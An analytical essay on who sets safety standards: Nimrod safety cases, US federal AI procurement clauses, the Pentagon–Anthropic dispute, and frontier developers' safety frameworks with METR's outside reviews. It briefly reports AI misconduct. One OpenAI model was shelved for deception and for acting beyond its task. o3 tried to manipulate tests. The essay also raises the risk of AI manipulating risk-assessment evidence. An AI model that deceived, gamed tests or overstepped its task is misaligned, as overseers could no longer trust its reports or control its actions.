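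Some critics think that Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people at the ministry. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on a campaigning website, argues that he dated the decline in airworthiness from 1998 and disregarded evidence that it began in the 1980s. According to the page, the ministry cut its direct airworthiness budget by 28% three times in a row from 1991. If each cut applied to what was left, 37% of the original budget remained. The review criticised a general for a much smaller target of 20%. The page also argues that the people named had no right of reply.

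A companion page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, defends Baber in particular. It says he should have inherited a working safety case, and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning one.

Committed opponents of the review wrote the website, and its budget figures need checking against the ministry's records. If they are right, the ministry had been losing the ability to judge its suppliers' work for much longer than Haddon-Cave said, and his two senior logistics officers deserve less of the blame. The findings about BAE and QinetiQ would hardly change. Earlier budget cuts might explain why the ministry had too few people to read BAE's reports, but they don't explain why QinetiQ approved reports it hadn't read.

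### Shorter cases and a separate regulator

In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations. He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but stop industry from writing them. The armed forces and their regulator would prepare them instead, with a major role for the aircraft's crews and mechanics. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case for its whole life.

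He proposed calling them "Risk Cases", so that their authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to show that an aircraft was safe. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He had found that military safety cases were often enormous, partly to justify the consultants' invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

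The ministry also created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. Under its manual, the official in charge of buying an aircraft owns the safety case until the aircraft enters service. Ownership then passes to a "duty holder", usually a senior commander, who is personally accountable for the risk to life. Companies still supply much of the evidence because they know the design best, and a contractor that operates military aircraft must own the safety case for its own flying. The regulator is part of the ministry, so it is less independent than an outside body would be. But the team that prepares a safety case no longer also declares it acceptable.

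### Whether the remedies worked

In 2013, Haddon-Cave said that the new authority had set to work immediately and was "well on the way to building a world-class organization". He was judging a reform he had proposed himself less than four years earlier.

The authority has been more critical, and its manual describes audits which found that people developing safety cases often understood them poorly, especially while the ministry was buying new aircraft. The teams responsible for the equipment still tended to lead the work, and too many cases collected evidence without a clear argument connecting it. These were among the faults Haddon-Cave had found in 2009. The authority commissioned research on the problem, which was reported in October 2016, and then rewrote its rules to require an explicit argument from the earliest stage of a purchase.

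Haddon-Cave's view of safety cases hadn't changed much between the review and 2017, when he called them "invaluable" but warned that they could become a "comfort blanket". None of these assessments compares accident rates before and after the reforms, so they can't show whether the changes saved lives.

His new name didn't last, and the ministry's general guidance for military equipment, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), still uses "Safety Case". It tells project teams to have qualified people write the documents and to arrange an independent review "where necessary", so a team under pressure could decide that it isn't. A companion page, ASEMS's *SMP02. Safety Committee*, lists the design organisation and the author of the safety case report as members of a project's safety committee, where they can answer questions but also help to oversee their own work.

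The 2024 guidance also covers older equipment that has never had a safety case, and says that "the majority, and most likely all, of the hazards" should already have been identified and controlled. This is close to the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". But the guidance also requires a fresh appraisal, using accident and defect records and what people remember about the equipment. In the Nimrod's case, those records would have included the fuel leaks and the ruptured duct.

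## United States federal AI contracts in 2025 and 2026

After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave wanted to stop industry from writing safety cases. US federal purchasing rules are less consistent about whether vendors may write the requirements. One rule generally bars a company that writes a specification from supplying the product, while another lets bidders propose the standards that the government will judge them by. In 2026 the government drafted its own terms for buying AI and revised them after sellers objected. In a separate dispute, Anthropic wanted stricter limits on the use of its models than the Pentagon would accept.

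### Two rules about who may write the standard

Both rules come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The first covers conflicts of interest. If a contractor prepares complete specifications for an existing product and an agency uses them in a competition, the contractor may not supply that product for a reasonable time, at least as long as the first production contract. A similar ban applies to a contractor that helps write the work statement for a system or service. The stated reason is that such a contractor might favour its own products. Under the regulation, agencies should normally write their own work statements.

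The rule has wide exceptions. A company that helped with the work statement may supply the system if it is the only source, if it took part in the design and development, or if more than one contractor worked on the statement. A company may describe its own product when the government asks, and industry representatives may help draft specifications under government supervision. Agency heads can also waive the rule. The argument for the developer exception is that the company that did the most advanced work will naturally design around what it knows, and excluding it could cause delays and reduce quality. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because the companies best able to write a good test are often the ones that built the model.

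The second rule applies to service contracts. An agency can issue a "statement of objectives", a short document that sets out the purpose, the results it needs and any constraints. Each bidder replies with its own work statement, which can include the performance standards. These standards must be measurable, and the agency must decide whether they meet its needs. The agency can also ask bidders to propose the plan for checking their work. The statement of objectives doesn't become part of the contract, so the winning bidder's work statement sets the terms.

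The rules conflict less than they appear to, because the first mainly protects rival bidders. A company that writes the specification for every bidder can write it to favour itself. When each bidder writes its own specification, none has that advantage, but each can still choose an easy test.

Suppose a tax agency wants software to draft replies to taxpayers' letters, and two bidders offer the same software, which gets 98% of simple letters right and 78% of complicated ones. One bidder proposes a test in which 5% of the letters are complicated, so the software would score 97%. The other proposes a random sample of the agency's own mail, in which 30% of the letters are complicated, so it would score 92%. The first bid looks better, and the conflict-of-interest rule wouldn't stop the agency from choosing it, so the agency itself has to notice that the tests differ.

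The wording described here predates an overhaul of the whole regulation that began in 2025. Agencies adopted the revised text through class deviations, which let them depart from the old rules before formal rulemaking. The Commerce Department's *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (2025), for example, replaced 14 earlier memos with one deviation covering every revised part, effective 15 January 2026. Formal rulemaking started in June 2026 with four of 12 planned proposals, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). One of the four covers service contracting, according to *Friday Flash* (2026), a sellers' newsletter from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. A company bidding in late 2026 therefore has to check which text the contracting agency has adopted, because the older wording may no longer apply.

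### What the White House budget office added

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires an impact assessment for uses with serious consequences. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. Under it, agencies "must communicate clear and specific requirements" that make it easy for companies to offer advanced products, and government policy is to use AI developed in the United States as much as possible.

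The memos give an agency a reason to decide what it needs before it talks to vendors, which Queensland Health never properly did. But they don't set an accuracy level, so the agency still has to choose the metric and pass threshold itself or accept a bidder's.

In July 2025 an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. According to the CIO Council's *AI Transparency Listening Session* (2025), OMB held listening sessions before writing its guidance on the order, with major model developers and with companies that build products on their models. The topics included which risks the companies monitor. The sessions were a sensible way to learn what the companies could test, but they also gave the companies an early chance to present their existing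 practices as the natural standard.

### GSA's three versions of an AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. It usually accepts a seller's standard commercial licence if it is consistent with federal law. In March 2026, GSA proposed replacing much of this practice for AI with its own clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would override any conflicting seller terms.

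Companies objected strongly. GSA extended the comment period and published a new draft on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August. It received more than 75 comments and issued a third version at the end of September in memo RGO-2026-01. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use this version immediately, before it took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, so it stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

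| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system is truthful | Must ensure the model is truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | The same, but it must disclose them if it cites bias when acting against the contractor | Keeps the right to test, on factors it chooses |
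| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Within 7 days, with more flexibility for unplanned changes and security emergencies | Within 7 days |
| Suspension | Until performance problems are fixed | The same | At any time |

The promise about factual answers became stricter in June and then much weaker in October. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a sellers' association, argued in its August letter, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), that no available model can guarantee truthful answers, and asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. It was right that the June wording demanded the impossible. Under that wording, if an agency's assistant answered 1,000 factual questions and got 80 wrong, each wrong answer would arguably have breached the contract.

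Under the October wording, a contractor that made a reasonable effort may comply whether its assistant gets 80 answers wrong or 300. GSA could have asked each contractor to promise a maximum error rate on an agreed set of questions, but it did not do so in any of the three versions. The association asked for "objective, testable criteria" on neutrality but only a softer duty on truthfulness, where a test is easier to design.

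The government's right to run its own tests makes up for some of this. Under the March draft, the government could test the system at any time, as configured for government users, and the contractor had to provide the tools to run the tests automatically. This is a big improvement on the test of Evolv's scanner, for which the seller drafted the criteria. A contractor also can't tune its model to questions it has never seen. But the clause sets no minimum score, and the right is of little use to an agency without staff who can design a good benchmark.

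The October clause also gives the government room to test for the wrong things. It lists bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government decides to test. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thinks an official could still use the clause to pressure a company politically, though less easily than under the drafts. A contractor would find it hard to defend itself against such pressure, because the government can suspend its model at any time without showing that the model performed badly.

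The seven-day notice covers changes that increase bias, loosen safety guardrails or make answers less accurate. In the first two drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. If a developer's update raises the number of wrong answers from 80 to 160 in every 1,000, a contractor that doesn't retest the model may never identify the change and so may never owe a notice. The government would do better to require a test after each update, or to run one itself.

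### What sellers won and lost

The association represents companies that sell to the government, many of which build on other developers' models. Its main complaint was that GSA would hold these companies responsible for things they can't see or change. Large model developers offer standard terms that they won't renegotiate for one customer, and they don't usually share their training data or internal tests. A contractor may therefore be unable to explain why a model's behaviour changed.

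| What sellers asked for | What the October clause does |
|---|---|
| A duty of effort on truthful answers | Requires "reasonable efforts" |
| No coverage of AI that contractors use internally | Leaves it out, unless the government receives or uses the AI or the contracting officer decides otherwise |
| A standard cap on the cost of removing a failed system | Caps it at 25% of the affected order |
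| No 72-hour notice for trivial breaches | Requires notice only of material violations |
| A softer duty to report weakened safeguards | Keeps the seven-day deadline |
| An exemption for AI features in commercial software | Covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools |
| Limits on overriding sellers' own terms | Overrides any terms that conflict |

The cap shifts some of the cost of failure to the buyer. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000, so if removing the system cost $800,000, the agency would pay the other $300,000. Some cap is reasonable, because the June draft left the percentage blank and bidders couldn't have priced the risk in advance. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the narrower notice of violations and several new definitions.

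The June draft exempted AI models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, and the association wanted the exemption extended to large business software platforms. GSA instead brought document and productivity tools under the clause. The suspension terms also became less favorable to sellers than in earlier drafts, which had tied suspension to performance problems.

The data company Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of another company's model. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, argued more constructively that whoever handles government data should protect it, and that a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may never see any. GSA largely accepted this and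 now applies the clause's requirements to subcontractors only if they handle government data. It didn't give the same relief from the rules on foreign control to models whose developers publish only the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as it gave to fully open models.

Like the Coast Guard, GSA wrote standards, showed them to industry and then relaxed some of them. But GSA published its drafts, and anyone could comment. It defined information that reveals how the government works much as Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed. Tillipman also welcomed the removal of most of the language on unbiased AI, which she considered unworkable. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which has no products to sell, called the final version a significant improvement. So the sellers' influence doesn't by itself show that the clause got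 worse. The weaker promise on accuracy is a loss, but it would matter much less if agencies used their right to test.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed terms that the Pentagon found too strict, whereas the worry in most of the earlier cases was that a seller's terms would be too lenient. The company sought assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the government refused any restrictions. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the Pentagon's demand as permission to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

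The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude it from certain contracts on security grounds. The effects reached beyond the original contract. In June 2026, Nextgov's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, could no longer use Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

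The government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A company that can change a model after selling it could, in principle, make it refuse an order during a military operation. The Pentagon's position can also be defended on democratic grounds. Elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and an unelected company would gain a veto if the military came to depend on its product.

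Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views. A seller can normally decide what to sell and on what terms, and a buyer that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The designation went beyond buying elsewhere because it treated the company as a danger. There is also a safety argument for Anthropic's two limits. A developer may know better than its customer how often a model makes mistakes, and an attack on the wrong target can't be undone. A surveillance law written when agents had to read each message may permit far more surveillance once software can read all of them.

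| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | A federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| Mid-November | The appeals court's ruling still stood |

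Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's security argument, while the California court saw the government's action as a response to what Anthropic had said. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) describes both rulings.

### When the seller's terms are the stricter ones

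A limit on autonomous weapons is a form of human oversight, because it requires a person to decide before the system's output leads to an attack. Here the seller asked for this check and the Pentagon refused to let a contract require it, even though a seller might prefer to omit a check that adds work and makes the product look less capable. The Pentagon wanted the law and its own rules to settle the question, so its refusal doesn't mean it planned to remove people from such decisions.

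Anthropic's conflict of interest was also weaker than usual. ShotSpotter's formula and Evolv's test criteria helped those companies make money, while Anthropic's limits cost it government business. A costly restriction is better evidence of real concern than a profitable one, but it isn't conclusive, because a company may gain other customers or keep valuable staff by refusing military work.

Stricter terms from a seller also protect people unreliably. Americans whose messages the government might collect are not parties to the contract. They benefit from the limit only while the company insists on it, and the company could drop it for a larger contract or under pressure from investors. The dispute may also discourage other sellers from objecting, because a company that sees a rival designated a security risk has a strong reason to offer the military whatever terms it wants.

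GSA's March draft came out soon after the break with Anthropic and took a similar position to the Pentagon's. It gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of the seller's discretionary policies. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) says this would have limited filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. The draft didn't require companies to retrain their models, so a model trained to refuse requests for help with tracking protesters could have kept refusing them. However, the company would probably have had to remove a separate filter that blocked the same requests.

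The draft was hard to reconcile with GSA's own safety terms. It would have required a contractor to warn the government when guardrails weakened, and also let the government insist on answers that some guardrails would block. A buyer can reasonably want both, for example if a hospital's researchers need information about poisons that a general filter withholds, but the draft didn't limit the override to such cases.

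Sellers objected, and the June version dropped both provisions. It limited the licence to each contract's purposes and to features that the company already sells commercially, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Here, a change that sellers wanted preserved a safeguard. They also had a commercial reason to want it, because maintaining a special version of a product for one customer is expensive. The government was willing to give up terms in these contracts that the Pentagon was defending in court for other contracts.

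### One agency sets and applies a secret benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, gives sellers almost no part in drafting the safety specification, though it covers the release of AI models and isn't a purchasing rule. It directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks developers in the voluntary scheme to share the model with it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

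The director of the NSA sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch mistakes. Unlike a seller, the NSA doesn't profit from a lenient result, but it can still choose a poor test and use it for years. The order also sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company can't tell whether it qualifies or challenge a refusal.

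Secrecy is partly justified because a published test of hacking skills could help developers train for it and show attackers which abilities matter. The federation therefore proposes outside assessors who can work with classified material. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, which already have secure facilities and experienced staff. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

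These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But those agreements make them depend on the government, and the federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage. They would be well placed to find technical errors but might be slower to tell a sponsor that its whole approach was wrong. If their reports stayed classified, nobody outside the government would know whether they had raised such an objection.

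## Frontier AI developers' own safety thresholds

National security agencies set the classified cyber benchmark, but for most other dangers the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) write the standards themselves. The developer identifies the dangers, designs the tests, sets the pass level and judges whether its own model has passed. A hospital or tax office that buys access to the model usually has no say in this.

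### How the frameworks work

OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy. Each covers a few severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. For each danger, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model that crosses the threshold can still go on sale if the developer decides its safeguards are good enough.

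Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help untrained people grow a dangerous virus. It asks 80 students to plan the work for a harmless substitute, half with the model and half with only a search engine. It sets the threshold at double the search-engine group's success rate. If 4 students succeed with the search engine and 7 with the model, the model is one success short of the threshold. The developer chose the students, the task and the doubling. With so few successes, luck could easily decide the result.

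### One risk from definition to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a useful framework to follow because an outside assessor has checked one of its thresholds. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The threshold the assessor checked concerns models that automate research, above all AI research. A model that is good at AI research could help build a better one, which could help build a better one still, and the other dangers the policy covers might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

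Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate (two years of progress in one year) and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and better methods together normally made training 9 times more effective each year, training would have to become about 81 times more effective in a year (9 × 9), not 18.

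Anthropic's policy doesn't name a test. The company dropped fixed tests in October 2024, arguing that they might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too quickly for its board to approve them in advance. Queensland's payroll tester found many errors by going beyond an agreed list, so flexibility can make testing stricter. But flexibility also lets a developer choose its evidence after seeing the results.

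In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions weren't detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the work.

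The next disagreement was about a number very close to the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 5 November | METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, but called this uncertain |
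| 10 November | Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold |

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the August report was less confident than the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

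METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it treated as an early warning.

METR's main measurement used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure of this too. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about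 12 times faster at their own work, but these polls measure how productive people feel and are weak evidence of how fast the models improve.

Ranges this wide let a developer defend almost any answer between "well below" and "well above". Anthropic chose the more cautious answer in November. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. The two November statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But Anthropic reached this decision five days after METR's report, in a document that has to satisfy securities law, so it is hard to know whether the company would have said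 the same without outside pressure.

Crossing the threshold doesn't stop a release, but it commits Anthropic to pursue several goals whatever its competitors do, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important evidence. The policy recommends that developers at this level make a strong argument that neither attackers nor the developer's own staff could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally, but it does promise to delay if necessary when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and it hasn't matched them. Anthropic judges whether either situation applies.

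The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about each risk report and any release that depends on it. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees with no financial stake in the company) only if they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

### How the threshold changed

Anthropic's threshold was more binding until February 2026. The company had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its policy replaced that commitment with a mix of company goals and industry recommendations. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

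Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticised the change. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and treats this as a question of whether the company's promises can be trusted. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic but hadn't yet joined when it made the earlier commitments, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists several commitments that Anthropic kept regardless of what competitors do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

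A commitment to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the developer, usually because of competition. Anthropic's argument would therefore justify dropping the commitment in nearly every case where it mattered. Karnofsky may still be right that a promise nobody will keep is worse than a modest one.

Anthropic also revised the definition of the threshold twice. In April it clarified that "double" referred to the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers, because it had found the original wording ambiguous. In July it clarified that progress had to double compared with its earlier rate, not with the rate it would have had without AI tools. For example, if progress without AI tools would have slowed to 60% of its old rate, perhaps because computing power had become scarce, and AI tools raised it to 150%, AI would be making research two and a half times as fast. The threshold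 would not be crossed, because overall progress would be only one and a half times as fast as before.

Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this example the slowdown from other causes might go on cancelling out the speedup from AI. That is a fair reading of the threshold's original purpose. However, the policy also gives a second reason to worry about automated research. AI systems might by then be doing much of the work behind the risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. A company whose research goes two and a half times as fast because of AI would have that problem whether or not overall progress had doubled.

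The July wording took effect one week before the date METR used to judge whether the models had crossed the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to get a better result, and the company later decided that it had met the stricter version. But the timing shows why a buyer might want someone other than the vendor to approve changes to a definition while the measurement is close to the threshold.

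### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made these previously voluntary frameworks legally binding. A large developer must publish a framework, explain in it how it sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow it. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it changes the framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

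The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do so. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

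| | California's SB 53 | The EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer, which must justify them to the EU's AI Office |
| Which risks | Those that meet the law's definition of catastrophic | At least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Outside testing | The developer must explain how it uses outside assessors | Generally required, with exceptions |
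| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | Since 1 January 2026 | Duties since 2 August 2025; the European Commission's power to fine since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 mostly enforces the developer's own terms. California's attorney general can sue a developer that promises to test each model with 200 trained chemists and uses 20, but a developer that promises "appropriate expert testing" and uses 20 has probably complied. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to make the safety framework vaguer. It also doesn't make every safety document binding. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

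The European rules go further. A signatory writes its own acceptance criteria, but the AI Office can ask for its reasons, run its own tests on the model and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale. The fines are also large enough to matter. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while a $1 million fine in California would cost it less than half an hour's revenue.

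Both sets of rules face political pressure. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still treats SB 53 as a law the company must follow. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the proposal didn't change the starting dates of the rules for general-purpose models.

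### When developers kept to their standards and when they didn't

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explains in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

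This is good evidence that a developer's own standard can stop a product. OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away and confirmed the reason. But the failure also made the model harder to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model's main improvement was supposed to be handling tasks without human help, and few customers would want to leave a deceptive model unsupervised. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it had a new product to sell until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be a model that was popular with customers and dangerous only to people who weren't buying it.

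Developers have also loosened their standards or missed their own deadlines.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and make the adjustment public. The same month, METR said it had been given little time to test two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have revealed higher performance, and it saw o3 trying to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

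In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference. The argument may be sound, but Anthropic should expect people to be suspicious because it dropped the requirement just before it would have had to meet it.

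The clearest missed commitment was xAI's. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months, but it didn't publish that version until August.

These cases show that the developer can usually change the terms when they become inconvenient, much as IBM and Queensland Health did. Anthropic at least publishes each change with a reason. None of the cases shows that a model caused a disaster because its developer relaxed a standard.

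Developers also assess their own progress. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building a system that could find ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its "bug bounty" programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the comparison, but it compared the system with what outsiders had found, so the target was harder to adjust than a score on a test of its own design.

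### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to let outside assessors work inside the company with employee-like access. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models, and set out the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

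The terms vary, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic changed within weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the older terms.

| | METR's review under the older terms | METR's work inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
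| Who set the scope | The review covered one section of Anthropic's report | METR controlled its methods, but Anthropic could decline requests for information | OpenAI and each assessor agreed on it |
| The company's power over the report | It could veto or redact | It can redact but not veto | It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic never used its veto or redacted anything under the older terms, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The newer terms appear stronger, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can't block METR's conclusions. But Anthropic removed far more under them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. The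 assessors could publish their main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but readers have to trust METR about the evidence they can't see.

More access probably explains much of the difference. The earlier reviewers saw only the internal report, while METR's staff had eleven weeks, benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. If the danger is a race to build more powerful AI, that is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also wants Congress to demand the full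 version.

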